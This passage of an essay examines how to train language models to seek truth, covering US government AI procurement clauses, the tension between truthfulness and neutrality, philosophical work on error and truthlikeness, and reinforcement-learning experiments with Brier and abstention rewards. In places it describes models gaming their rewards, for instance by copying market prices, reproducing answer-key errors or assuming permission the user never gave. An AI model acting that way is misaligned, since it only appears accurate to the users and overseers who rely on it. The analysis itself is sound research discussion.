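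In *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, Hickok (2026) objects that vendors evaluate themselves and that users' complaints go to the vendor, who has an interest in playing them down. OMB also asked agencies to amend existing contracts only where practicable. Hickok's main example is Grok. Her organisation and others warned OMB that Grok was neither objective nor neutral, citing its claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa and its apparent scepticism about the Holocaust death toll. Agencies kept expanding its use, including on a Defense Department platform with more than three million users.

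Hickok also argues that language models have no mechanism for determining whether something is true. This goes too far, because models can search for evidence and developers can train them on problems with checkable answers. Her complaint about enforcement doesn't depend on this argument, and the claims she cites seem to be about as strong a reason for an agency to act as one could expect.

### From "commercial efforts" to "reasonable efforts"

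The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that many agencies use, tried to turn the principles into contract terms. Its first draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (March 2026), required contractors to "make commercial efforts to ensure" that their systems followed the principles, and to evaluate outputs regularly "against verified factual sources". The second phrase comes close to describing an answer key, but the draft doesn't specify who verifies the sources. The draft also let the government run its own automated tests for truthfulness and bias at any time, without revealing them.

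GSA's revised draft in June was stricter about truth, though it relaxed much of the rest of the clause. Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026) point out in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* that GSA dropped the words "commercial efforts", so contractors had to "ensure" compliance. No developer could honestly promise compliance. Kalai and colleagues' lower bound on errors applies to base models, and later training has reduced false answers but not eliminated them.

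The Association for Competitive Technology (2026), which represents small software companies, objected that the government could end contracts arbitrarily. The government would have to reveal its test methods only when using them as grounds for termination. A contractor that worked hard to follow a reasonable reading of the principles could still lose its contract because an official read them differently. The association accepted that secrecy could stop companies from building models to pass one particular test, but asked for at least a general description of the tests when a contract is signed.

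Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) noted that the June draft required written notice and a chance to correct the problem before termination for cause. The association complained that GSA had set no minimum time for this.

It also objected to a ban on intentionally embedding ideological judgements through methods such as selecting training data. Every developer has to select training data, so on a broad reading virtually every model would be in breach. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reports a related point from a coalition of contractors, that a company reselling someone else's model cannot guarantee its neutrality. Palantir, a data-analysis company that supplies AI platforms to the government, asked GSA to withdraw the rule.

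GSA gave way on much of this. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) describes the final clause, which took effect on 19 October 2026. It requires contractors to use "reasonable efforts" to design, train and configure a model so that it prioritises accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity when users want facts or analysis. The model must also acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. GSA dropped the ban on embedding partisan judgements and capped a contractor's liability for the cost of removing a model after termination for cause at 25% of the affected order. The clause applies as a departure from GSA's normal regulations, with formal rulemaking to follow.

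A contractor with a duty to make reasonable efforts does not breach it just because its model gives a false answer. An agency would have to show that the contractor had been careless, for instance by never testing the model for accuracy. But the government may run tests for truthfulness and "unsolicited ideological content" and suspend a model at any time, so a contractor can lose business without breaching anything.

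Lawyers and campaigners who had criticised the drafts mostly welcomed the change. Jessica Tillipman, a specialist in procurement law, said it reflected how unworkable the requirement had been, both technically and contractually (Will, 2026, *'Hallelujah'*). Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought the shorter text left less room for political misuse, though an official could still use it to pressure a vendor.

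### Can a model be truthful and neutral at once?

The executive order requires both truth and neutrality, but an earlier experiment suggests that training for truth may make a model less neutral. In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay and colleagues (2024) trained reward models, which score answers in preference training, to rate true statements above false ones. Few of the statements were about politics. When given matched pairs of left-leaning and right-leaning political statements, the reward models tended to score the left-leaning one higher.

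Many political statements express values that no fact could settle, so this result doesn't show that the left is right more often. The training data may have contained subtle political cues, or the models may already have associated a factual style with one side. The models are also old, and newer ones may behave differently. Still, a model trained to be more truthful could do worse on a test of neutrality. The order gives no guidance on which principle should take priority if that happens.

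### Rules that depend on context

OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document describing how the company wants its models to behave, treats truthfulness and objectivity as defaults that explicit instructions can override. This is sensible, because otherwise a model couldn't write a villain's lines or help a student prepare for a debate. But it means the same sentence can break the rules in one conversation and not in another. To judge whether ChatGPT broke them by writing that the Earth is flat, an observer needs to know whether the user asked for a flat-earther's speech.

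Turning this rule into a training signal would require first judging what the user had asked for. A model trained hard on that signal might learn to assume permission the user never gave, for instance by treating an obvious hope for good news as a request for it.

Anthropic deals with the same problem by applying its honesty rules only to sincere assertions, so a persuasive essay that Claude writes on request does not count as Claude's own claim. In its constitution, Anthropic also asks Claude to be even-handed only where informed people disagree because their values differ or the evidence is ambiguous, and to speak plainly where the evidence is clear. This removes much of the conflict between neutrality and truthfulness, provided that Claude can tell the two kinds of question apart.

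The constitution's passage on truth-seeking says Claude should follow the evidence where it leads and examine convenient conclusions at least as strictly as inconvenient ones. It adds that this can take courage, for example when it means disagreeing with experts or telling people things they would rather not hear. Of the four sets of rules, the constitution comes closest to describing how a model should form its beliefs as well as what it should state.

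Detecting a breach of the demand for equal scrutiny usually requires comparing replies. For example, a tester could give Claude two studies with the same design and weaknesses, one supporting a conclusion the user hopes for and the other opposing it. If Claude finds the weaknesses only in the unwelcome study, it has broken the rule. The tester does not need to know which conclusion is true, but does need to be sure that the studies are equally good. However, a model could pass by being equally careless with both.

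## Which truths should count, and how should error be weighed against ignorance?

GSA's contract clause calls for contractors to provide models that are accurate and acknowledge uncertainty, but it doesn't specify how many questions a model may leave unanswered to avoid one wrong answer. A developer who builds a reward has to decide this, as well as which questions matter most and how much credit to give an answer that is wrong but close, because the instruction to believe what is true doesn't settle any of these choices.

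### Two aims that pull apart

The philosopher William James observed in *The Will to Believe* (1897) that knowing the truth and avoiding error are separate commandments. A person who believes nothing makes no mistakes but also learns nothing, while believing everything one hears means picking up many truths along with many falsehoods.

James was answering William Clifford, who held that it is always wrong to believe anything on insufficient evidence. James thought Clifford held this rule mostly out of a private horror of being fooled. He compared Clifford to a general who tells his soldiers to avoid every battle because they might get hurt.

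But James recommended boldness only where waiting for evidence could do harm. If we demand proof that a new acquaintance likes us before we show any warmth, for example, the friendship may never begin. In most scientific questions, he thought, we lose little by waiting.

People ask language models some questions that can wait for an answer and others that they must act on right away. A historian asking who wrote an unsigned letter can wait for a better source. A parent asking at midnight whether a child's rash needs a hospital has to decide then, and may be better off with a fairly reliable answer than with none.

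### Putting a price on error

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs c points. A model with probability p of being right can expect this score from answering:

p − c(1 − p)

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses c points, and abstaining earns 0. A model with probability p of being right expects p − c(1 − p) points from answering, which is above zero only when p is greater than c/(1 + c). That threshold is 50% if c is 1 and 75% if c is 3. A model that is 60% sure should therefore answer when c is 1, where it expects 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 points, and abstain when c is 3, where it expects 0.6 − 1.2 = −0.6. In ordinary right-or-wrong marking, c is 0.

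We can apply this to the two models that Kalai and colleagues compared. Model A abstains when it is unsure and scores 70 whatever the penalty is. Model B guesses, makes 20 mistakes, and scores 80 − 20c, where c is the penalty for each wrong answer. Model B scores higher if c is less than half a point, and Model A scores higher if c is more. Since the two models have the same knowledge, their ranking depends only on the penalty.

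Kalai and colleagues suggest stating a confidence threshold t in each question's instructions and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a mistake. Ideally, the penalty would reflect the harm a mistake would do, but they consider this impractical because harm depends on the problem, the application and the users. They accept that the stated thresholds may be somewhat arbitrary. Stating the threshold allows one model to be the best at every threshold. If it is hidden, a model that often declines to answer will score best under some penalties and one that rarely declines under others.

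Developers could also let users choose how to weigh error against ignorance. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) points out that a fixed penalty represents only one attitude to risk, and reports training a single model to follow a confidence target stated in the prompt. But most users will probably never state a target, so developers would still have to choose a default.

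No penalty can give a model an accurate estimate of how likely it is to be right. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026), a paper on short factual questions, makes this point about its own scoring rule, which it describes as only an incentive. If a model is 90% confident in answers that are right half the time, it will answer when it should abstain wherever the confidence required for answering is set between 50% and 90%.

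Another option is to have the model state its probability and let each reader decide whether that is high enough to act on. Developers can train for this by penalizing the model with the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome. They then don't need to set one threshold for everyone, but attitudes to risk may still affect the probability itself. Pettigrew (2021), in *Epistemic Risk and the Demands of Rationality*, argues that people with different attitudes to epistemic risk can rationally assign quite different probabilities on the same evidence.

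### Levi's trade between safety and information

Often a model can correctly give only a vague answer, such as the decade of a battle rather than the year. In *Gambling with Truth* (1967), the philosopher Isaac Levi proposed a way to choose between vague and exact conclusions. He treated accepting a conclusion as a bet in which one wants the conclusion to be both true and informative.

Olsson (2006), in *Potential Answers*, illustrates the proposal with a chemist who wants to predict the colour of a liquid after a reaction. She gives red a probability of 90% and white 9%, which leaves 1% for blue. Each possible conclusion gets the score

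Q − bM

Q is the probability that the conclusion is true. M measures how much the conclusion leaves open. If the three colours count equally, M is 1/3 for "red", 2/3 for "red or white", and 1 if the chemist rules nothing out. Her boldness, b, is how much she cares about information compared with safety.

| Conclusion | Score if b = 0 | Score if b = 0.2 | Score if b = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
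| Red or white | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.79 |
| Red, white or blue | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.70 |

With a boldness of 0, the chemist never commits to anything. At 0.2 she concludes that the liquid will be red or white, and at 0.3 that it will be red. Levi capped boldness, b, at 1. A contradiction leaves nothing open but has no chance of being true, so it scores 0. Refusing to commit scores 1 − b, so under this cap a contradiction can never score higher.

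The best conclusion also depends on how we divide up the question. Suppose b is 0.25. If the chemist is choosing among three colours, she should conclude "red or white", which scores 0.823, rather than "red", which scores 0.817. If we ask her only whether the liquid will be red, and count "red" and "not red" as equally informative, M for "red" becomes 1/2. "Red" then scores 0.775 and a refusal to commit scores 0.75, so she should now conclude that it will be red, even though her evidence and her boldness have not changed.

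Olsson doubts that "red or white" is an answer, since a chemist who wanted to know the colour would keep investigating. This seems right about the chemist, but it isn't a reason to forbid vague conclusions. A model that has used all its evidence should report the possibilities that remain.

### Trivial truths

A model rewarded only for accuracy could answer every question with a tautology such as "either it will rain or it won't". Levi's rule discourages this because a tautology rules nothing out. However, a telephone number rules out billions of others, so it is very informative by this kind of measure. The philosopher William Alston remarked that if we wanted only to collect truths, we could do no better than memorise telephone directories.

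Alston concluded that inquiry aims at truths that matter to us. Treanor (2012), in *Trivial Truths and the Aim of Inquiry*, quotes him and several others who compare a trivial sentence, such as one giving the distance between two grains of sand, with a weighty one about how stars form. Since we would rather know the second, they infer that we must want something besides truth. This inference works only if the two sentences contain equal amounts of truth, which Treanor finds implausible. Treanor compares counting sentences to measuring whisky by the number of swigs. "Affan has a daughter and a son" contains more truth than "Affan has a daughter", and such differences don't always show in the grammar. Bertrand Russell observed that "Socrates is dead" combines two statements, that Socrates was alive and that he is not alive now.

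Treanor's objection applies directly to factuality rewards that are computed by splitting an answer into claims and counting them. A program that splits the sentence about Socrates in two will reward it twice instead of once. Treanor does not offer a better unit, though, and his argument leaves open whether importance also matters. A patient who asks about a drug wants to hear about the dangerous interaction first, even if another sentence contains more truth.

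It is unclear what makes one topic more important than another. The philosopher Grimm, who contrasts the physics done at CERN with facts about grains of sand, doubts that we can separate a topic's purely intellectual importance from its practical importance as cleanly as many have supposed.

A user who asks a specific question has already done much of the choosing about which truths count. But developers still decide how much each kind of question contributes to the total score whenever they assemble a set of questions, even if they never write down a weight. On a set of 90 trivia questions and 10 medical ones, a model that got 95% of the trivia and 60% of the medicine right would score 91.5, and a model that got 80% and 90% right would score 81. If the set had 50 questions of each kind, the first model would score 77.5 and the second 85.

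Developers could weight questions by how often people ask them, which is reasonable for an assistant. But this would give almost no weight to questions that few people have thought of, including many that lead to discoveries. Developers could instead weight questions by the harm a mistake would do, but they would first have to judge which harms are worst.

### Wrong, but closer

Marking answers right or wrong also ignores how wrong they are. The solar system has eight planets, and someone who believes it has nine is much closer to the truth than someone who believes it has nine billion (an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Truthlikeness*, 2001). Right-or-wrong marking gives both answers zero. The Brier score doesn't distinguish them either if both people are certain.

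This is a serious problem for scientific theories, because most good theories of the past have turned out to be strictly false. *In Defense of the Notion of Truthlikeness* (Johansson, 2016) quotes the philosopher Karl Popper, who wanted scientists to be able to say "with a good conscience" that Einstein's theory of gravity is probably not true but is a better approximation than Newton's. LatGPT's case was similar. Copernicus believed that planets moved in circles, so his theory was also false, and a reward for exact truth alone would not have trained LatGPT to prefer it to the Church's astronomy.

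Popper proposed defining a theory's closeness to the truth, also called verisimilitude or truthlikeness, in terms of its true and false logical consequences. Under his definition, one theory is closer to the truth than another if it has all of the other's true consequences and more, without any additional false ones. It is also closer if it has only some of the other's false consequences and keeps all the true ones.

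In 1974 Pavel Tichý and David Miller independently proved that no false theory can be closer to the truth than another by this definition. Suppose, for example, that the day is hot, rainy and windy. Anna forecasts a cold, rainy and windy day, and Ben forecasts a cold, dry and windy one. Anna has made one mistake and Ben two, so her forecast ought to be closer to the truth.

- Anna's forecast has a true consequence that Ben's lacks, "it is rainy". But combining this with her mistake gives "it is rainy and cold", which is false and does not follow from Ben's forecast.
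- Ben's forecast has a false consequence that Anna's lacks, "it is dry". But it also implies "it is not both cold and rainy", which is true because the day is hot, and which Anna's forecast contradicts.

Each forecast has a truth and a falsehood that the other lacks, so Popper's definition cannot rank them. *Why Popper's definition of truthlikeness fails* (Oddie and Cevolani, 2022) sets out the general proof, which uses the same two steps. If a false theory gains a truth, it also gains a new falsehood, formed by joining that truth to one of its existing falsehoods. If it loses a falsehood g but keeps another falsehood f, it also loses the statement "if f, then g", which logicians count as true whenever f is false.

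If we compared theories only by their true consequences, as Popper was tempted to do, we could improve any false theory by adding claims to it, even false ones. For example, "there are nine planets, all made of green cheese" would be closer to the truth than "there are nine planets".

Tichý suggested something more intuitive, which is to count mistakes about basic features. Anna makes one, Ben makes two, and Carla, who forecasts a cold, dry and still day, makes three. Miller objected that this depends on which features we treat as basic. Call a day Minnesotan if it is both hot and rainy or neither, and Arizonan if it is both hot and windy or neither. The actual day is hot, Minnesotan and Arizonan. Speakers of this odd language can describe every kind of day that we can, but they count the mistakes differently:

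| Forecast | Mistakes about hot, rainy, windy | Mistakes about hot, Minnesotan, Arizonan |
|---|---|---|
| Anna: cold, rainy, windy | 1 | 3 |
| Ben: cold, dry, windy | 2 | 2 |
| Carla: cold, dry, still | 3 | 1 |

The order has reversed. We have no logical reason to prefer our own vocabulary, because speakers of the other language can define "rainy" as "both hot and Minnesotan or neither". A program that splits forecasts into claims would have the same problem, counting two of Anna's three claims as correct in our language and none in theirs.

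One reply is that some properties are more natural than others. Rain and wind have causes and effects in a way that being Minnesotan does not, and developed science is the best guide to which properties are natural. Critics answer that we cannot estimate how close a theory is to the truth if we don't yet know which properties are natural. That seems too pessimistic, because evidence about what causes what can also be evidence about which properties to count.

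Tichý gave a more radical reply, denying that the two languages describe the same possibilities. Anna's forecast differs from the actual day in one respect in our language and in three respects in the other, so he concluded that the languages cannot be exact translations of each other. This removes the contradiction but leaves forecasters who use different languages with no common measure of who is closer to the truth. To compare them, we would have to hold that one vocabulary is better, which brings back the appeal to natural properties.

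I think the appeal to natural properties is good enough for most everyday questions, because people don't ask models about properties like "Arizonan". But a version of the problem arises with ordinary numbers. Suppose 100 people in a town have a disease, and two models estimate 10 and 250. The first estimate is closer in absolute terms, because it is off by 90 and the second is off by 150. But the second is closer in proportion, at 2.5 times too high compared with ten times too low. A developer who wants to give partial credit has to choose one of these measures, and the better choice depends on what people will use the estimate for.

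Philosophers also disagree about whether a score for probabilities can take into account how close a false answer is to the truth. James Joyce argues that ordinary scores already do this indirectly. Someone who believes, as Kepler did, that the Earth's orbit is an ellipse will also believe many related truths, such as that its distance from the Sun varies, and will earn credit for those. Graham Oddie replies that this doesn't work if we count every consequence, since any two complete but false answers have equally many true consequences. He also argues that no score can meet a natural requirement of closeness and still be proper. A score is proper if forecasters can expect to do best by stating the probabilities they actually hold. Schoenfield, in *Accuracy and Verisimilitude*, argues that a proper score can reward closeness. This matters to developers who want to reward closeness, because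 a reward that isn't proper can encourage a model to misstate its confidence.

### Does this make the goal arbitrary?

Levi accepted that scientists have to make value judgements in their work. According to Olsson's *The Pragmatism of Isaac Levi* (2006), Levi thought the relevant values, such as simplicity and explanatory power, were distinct from moral and political ones. Those values may be enough for a model that only does physics, but not for a general assistant, because the right penalty for a false statement about a drug depends partly on how badly it could hurt someone.

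These judgements do not make the goal arbitrary, because many comparisons between models have the same result whatever penalty we choose. A third model that correctly answered 80 of Kalai and colleagues' questions and abstained on the rest would score 80 at any penalty. It would always outscore Model A, and it would outscore Model B whenever the penalty is above zero.

A more general result, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the Ramsey–Good theorem, is that a rational agent can never expect to do worse by looking at free evidence before choosing. Suppose the earlier model, which is 60% sure of its answer, can consult a source that will certainly settle the question. Checking raises its expected score from 0.2 to 1 if a mistake loses one point, and from 0 to 1 if a mistake loses three, since in that case it would otherwise abstain. Bold and cautious developers should therefore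 both want the model to check.

The theorem gives no reason to gather evidence that could not change any decision. Miller objected that in much of theoretical science, scientists investigate questions without expecting the answers to affect what anyone does. A developer who wants a model to pursue such questions has to give them weight for their own sake.

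## What does training achieve where answers can be checked?

Truth-seeking is easiest to train on questions with an answer key, although the developer still has to set penalties and choose the questions. Since 2025, researchers have used answer keys to train models on factual questions, mathematics and forecasts of news events.

### Why the Brier score rewards real confidence

The Brier score penalises a model by the squared difference between its stated probability and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one). If the true probability of being right is p and the model states q, it loses (1 − q)² with probability p and q² with probability 1 − p. Its expected loss is

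p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

Changing q has no effect on the last term, and (q − p)² is smallest when q equals p. The model therefore does best by stating its real chance of being right. For an answer with a 70% chance, the losses are:

| Stated probability | Loss if right | Loss if wrong | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
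| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 0.30 |

Squaring the difference is essential. If the penalty were the plain difference, a model with a 70% chance of being right would receive an average penalty of 0.42 for stating 70% and only 0.30 for stating 100%, so it would do best by claiming to be certain.

A right-or-wrong reward does not depend on q, the model's stated confidence. A correct answer earns one point whether the model calls it 51% likely or certain, so the reward does not train the stated confidence to be accurate. If the model's confidence is instead the probability with which it picks each option, training with this reward inflates it. Suppose one of two options has a 60% chance of being right. A model that picks that option 60% of the time is right 52% of the time, while a model that always picks it is right 60% of the time. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026), a paper on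 calibrated decisions, accordingly predicts that models trained this way will be overconfident.

### Rewarding both the answer and the confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) tested both kinds of reward on a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, in *Beyond Binary Rewards*. They used 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, a benchmark whose questions require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so the model often had good reason to be unsure.

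Calibration error here is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy across ten groups of answers, sorted by confidence. Training with a right-or-wrong reward raised accuracy from 40% to 63% but left a calibration error of 0.37. A model that claimed to be certain of every answer and was right 63% of the time would have the same error.

They then subtracted the Brier loss from the reward:

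reward = correct − (q − correct)²

Here "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. With the Brier loss alone, a model could avoid any loss by giving an absurd answer to every question and stating a probability of 0. The point for correctness removes that loophole. A model that states its true chance p of being right has an expected reward of p − p(1 − p) = p², so it does best by giving its most likely answer and stating its real confidence.

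Not every proper score works when combined with a point for correctness. The logarithmic score penalises a confident mistake without limit. With this score, an answer with a 50% chance of being right, stated with 50% confidence, would have an expected reward of 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19. An answer certain to be wrong, stated with 0% confidence, would get a higher reward of 0.

Training with the combined Brier reward left accuracy almost unchanged at 62% and reduced calibration error to 0.03. The model also wrote an analysis of its own uncertainty before stating a probability, but this accounts for only a small part of the gain. When the researchers told the trained model to skip the analysis, its calibration error rose only to 0.09. Writing such an analysis reduced the error of the model trained on right-or-wrong rewards only to 0.34.

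### Rewarding "I don't know"

A model can also express uncertainty by declining to answer. In *TruthRL*, published at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave a model 1 point for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −1 for a wrong answer. With these scores, a model should answer when it is more than 50% sure. For comparison, they trained other models with an ordinary reward that gave −1 for anything but a right answer.

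The two rewards differ most on questions the model cannot answer. Suppose it replies to one twice, once with a falsehood and once with "I don't know". Under the ordinary reward, both replies score −1, so the algorithm adjusts nothing. Under the new reward, "I don't know" scores 0, which is above the average of the two, so it becomes more probable. But if most replies to a question are right, the average is above 0 and "I don't know" becomes less probable.

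Wei and colleagues trained two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, on a set of factual questions called CRAG. They tested them on CRAG and three other benchmarks (NaturalQuestions, HotpotQA and MuSiQue), both with and without documents to consult. These are the averages for the Llama model across all four benchmarks, with documents:

| Training | Right | Wrong | Declined | Right minus wrong |
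|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 37.7% | 54.1% | 8.2% | −16.4 |
| Ordinary reward | 52.2% | 47.7% | 0.1% | 4.5 |
| TruthRL | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% | 25.6 |

TruthRL lowered the rate of false answers by 28.9 percentage points compared with ordinary reinforcement learning, or about 61% in relative terms. It raised the truthfulness score, the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones, by 21.1 points. The pattern was similar for the Qwen model, and for both models when they had no documents.

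TruthRL also reduced right answers by 7.8 percentage points, and it was trained to increase the truthfulness score itself. We can check how much the comparison depends on the way that score weighs wrong answers by giving one point for each right answer and subtracting c points for each wrong one. The ordinary model then scores 52.2 − 47.7c and the TruthRL model 44.4 − 18.8c, so TruthRL scores higher whenever c is above about 0.27. For most uses, a wrong answer probably does at least that much harm.

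The model also seems to have learned when to decline. On a subset of CRAG questions that almost no method could answer, it declined 84.5% of the time and answered the rest incorrectly. The model trained with the ordinary reward gave false answers to nearly all the questions in the subset.

### Training on the future

Forecasting is a better test than factual questions of whether a model can judge evidence, because the model may have seen the answers to factual questions during pre-training but cannot have seen the outcomes of later events.

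Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, trained a model with 14 billion weights on yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, a site where people bet on events, and on 100,000 more questions generated by software. The model read news headlines from before the forecast date, stated a probability, and received the negative Brier score as its reward. Its forecasts on 1,265 new questions, each the average of seven attempts, had a Brier score of 0.190, compared with 0.215 for the untrained model and 0.202 for o1, a much larger OpenAI model. Always saying 50% would have scored 0.25. Polymarket's own prices were still much more accurate, with a score of 0.151.

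Some versions of the model became very overconfident even though the Brier score is proper. One gave a probability of exactly zero to Donald Trump saying "Ukraine" at least 20 times at a press event with the French president. The cause was a common step in reinforcement learning that divides each score's distance from the average by the spread of the scores. With this step, 39% of forecasts were in the lowest or highest tenth of the scale, compared with 8% without it.

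*AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a general formula for the distortion. Suppose an event has an 80% chance of happening and the model's forecasts cluster around 80%. If the event happens, the forecasts all receive similar scores. If it doesn't, their scores differ about four times as much, and these larger differences would teach the model not to go higher. Dividing by the spread shrinks them to the size of the smaller ones. According to the formula, training then pushes the model as if the event had a 94% chance. Once the model says 94%, the target moves to about 98%. A developer can therefore choose the right reward and still train the model to be overconfident because of a detail of the algorithm.

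Yes-or-no questions also give a model few chances to think of an answer nobody has suggested. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*, used language models to write open-ended questions from news articles, such as who will be confirmed as Ukraine's prime minister by 17 July 2025. They trained a model with 8 billion weights on about 52,000 such questions, all about events up to April 2025, and compared three rewards.

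Rewarding accuracy alone produced such poor confidence estimates that the model scored worse than if it had put a probability of 0 on every answer. With the reward that Damani and colleagues used, the model answered "Unknown", with almost no confidence, to about 40% of the questions. This happened because an answer with probability p of being right has an expected reward of p², so a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns only 0.01 more on average than "Unknown", which gives the model little incentive to look for one. Chandak and colleagues added another point for correctness, which raised the value of that guess to 0.11. "Unknown" fell to about 4% of answers and accuracy improved, while the Brier score stayed the same. TruthRL would have counted many of the "Unknown" answers as successes, but a model that never makes unlikely guesses can't learn which of them are right.

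After the full training, the model had a better Brier score on new questions than GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model about 15 times its size.

In both of these experiments, the researchers supplied the news, but Ye and colleagues trained GLM-4.5-Air to find its own. The model searched an archive that held only articles published by the forecast date, stated its probabilities, and repeated this at several later dates before the outcome. With training, its Brier score fell from 0.731 to 0.626 on one benchmark and from 0.612 to 0.528 on another. (These scores add up the squared errors for every possible outcome, so they tend to be higher than Turtel and colleagues' scores.) The researchers also had trained and untrained models forecast from each other's evidence, and found that training had improved both how the model searched and how it used what it found. Of these experiments, theirs comes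 closest to rewarding inquiry, because a model that searches well is likely to score better.

### How the best systems compare with people

Superforecasters are people with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems, including ones from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind, were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. In preliminary results, 17 systems ranked above the superforecasters on questions generated from data series such as share prices.

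Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, was unconvinced. Its *Not So Fast* points out that the human forecasts date from 2024, when the superforecasters worked mostly alone and rarely updated them. The institute acknowledges that its comparison relies on a statistical extrapolation that grows less reliable with time. It planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

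Good Judgment also suspects that the AI systems lean on market prices, which ForecastBench shows them for some questions. Forecasts by an older model, GPT-4.5, correlated at 0.994 with the prices it saw. Dominus (2026) calculated that, as of 11 August, none of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench had reliably beaten the price they were given. That includes the superforecasters, so the result doesn't show that people are better. A model that copies a good market price scores very well without investigating anything, which is a weakness in the Brier score as a reward for truth-seeking.

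The newest direct comparison of professional forecasters and AI systems comes from Metaculus, a forecasting platform where both answer the same questions in the same season. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.935). In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by 20 points. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot this summer.

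An AI system also won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026). In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) compares such tournaments to exhibition matches. A year earlier he wrote that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters, but he now thinks they are close.

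AI systems are therefore roughly level with the best human forecasters on questions of this kind. It is unclear how much of this is due to training on outcomes. Cassi's system, which led the ForecastBench ranking, uses an ensemble of models and an elaborate process for finding and filtering news. A developer could build both without using a Brier reward.

### Late, selective and faulty answer keys

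A model's forecast about 2040 can't be scored until 2040. Researchers avoid this delay by training on events that happened after the model's pre-training data ended. They can't include questions about the distant future in the training set.

The method also fails if the outcome leaks. Chandak and colleagues found that more than 40% of the questions they had selected contained the answer, and training on unfiltered questions made their model worse at forecasting. Turtel and colleagues showed their model each question only once, in date order, because repeating questions taught it the outcomes. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) recommends testing models on questions that were still open during training.

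Questions with clear answers are also not representative of what people want to know. Chandak and colleagues generated about 745,000 questions and kept 7% of them. They rejected many because the source article did not settle the answer unambiguously, and they required answers to be short and not numerical, usually a name or a place. Training on such questions can help a model predict who will become prime minister of Ukraine, but not whether the appointment will be good for the country. The main betting and forecasting sites all over-represent American politics, and Polymarket also has a great many questions about cryptocurrency prices.

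Even a carefully built answer key contains mistakes. When Chandak and colleagues gave a strong model the article behind each training question, its answer matched the key 95% of the time, which suggests that up to 5% of the entries were wrong or unclear. If errors occurred at that rate and were random, a calibrated model would learn to report 95% confidence where it should be certain. Consistent errors would be worse, because the model could earn more reward by learning to reproduce them, as LatGPT would if its examiners marked from church texts.

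The program that compares answers with the key can also be at fault. When Wei and colleagues replaced their language-model judge with a simple rule-based check, the model almost stopped answering. It was wrong on 3.6% of questions and right on practically none. A likely explanation is that the check rejected right answers because of their wording, so the model could expect less reward for answering than for abstaining.

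Finally, a model can reach the right answer by bad reasoning. A random guess on a yes-or-no question is right half the time, and training reinforces whatever reasoning preceded the lucky answer. The Brier score can also reward the worse forecast on a single question. If an event has a 70% chance of happening, a careless forecaster who says 90% will score better than a careful one who says 70% seven times out of ten. Only the average over many questions shows who is better.

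A guess is much less likely to be right by luck when the question is open-ended. In mathematics, software can sometimes check every step of a proof, but nothing similar exists for a forecast. Wei and colleagues had a language model grade the reasoning behind answers to factual questions. The reasoning scored an average of 92% for right answers and 12% for wrong ones, which suggests that few of the right answers were lucky. But when they added the reasoning grade to the reward, the reasoning score rose by only 2.5 points and truthfulness fell by about 1 point.

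### Does calibration carry over?

Developers can build answer keys for only a few kinds of question, so it matters whether a model that learns to be calibrated on those is also calibrated on others.

The evidence so far is encouraging but limited. Damani and colleagues tested their HotpotQA models on six other benchmarks, covering trivia, mathematics, common sense and graduate-level science. Training with the right-or-wrong reward raised the calibration error on these benchmarks from the original model's 0.40 to 0.46. Training with the Brier reward lowered it to 0.21, with slightly better accuracy. Still, at 0.21, the model's stated confidence differed from its actual accuracy by about 21 percentage points on average, compared with 3 on the kind of question it was trained on. The model also sometimes gave high probabilities to several answers that couldn't all be right.

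TruthRL's training on factual questions carried over a little to school mathematics, where wrong answers fell from 16.3% to 12.7% and right answers rose slightly. Chandak and colleagues found that training a model to forecast improved its calibration on obscure facts and academic exams, a bigger change of subject. But training only on open-ended forecasts did not improve the model's yes-or-no forecasts, so a change of format can matter more than a change of subject.

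All of these tests used questions with answer keys, because nobody can compute calibration error without one. A model that reports 80% confidence in a theory of consciousness may be applying an ability to estimate its own reliability that it learned in training, or it may just be repeating a number that was rewarded on other questions, and no calibration test can distinguish the two.

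## Can human judges or AI debates replace an answer key?

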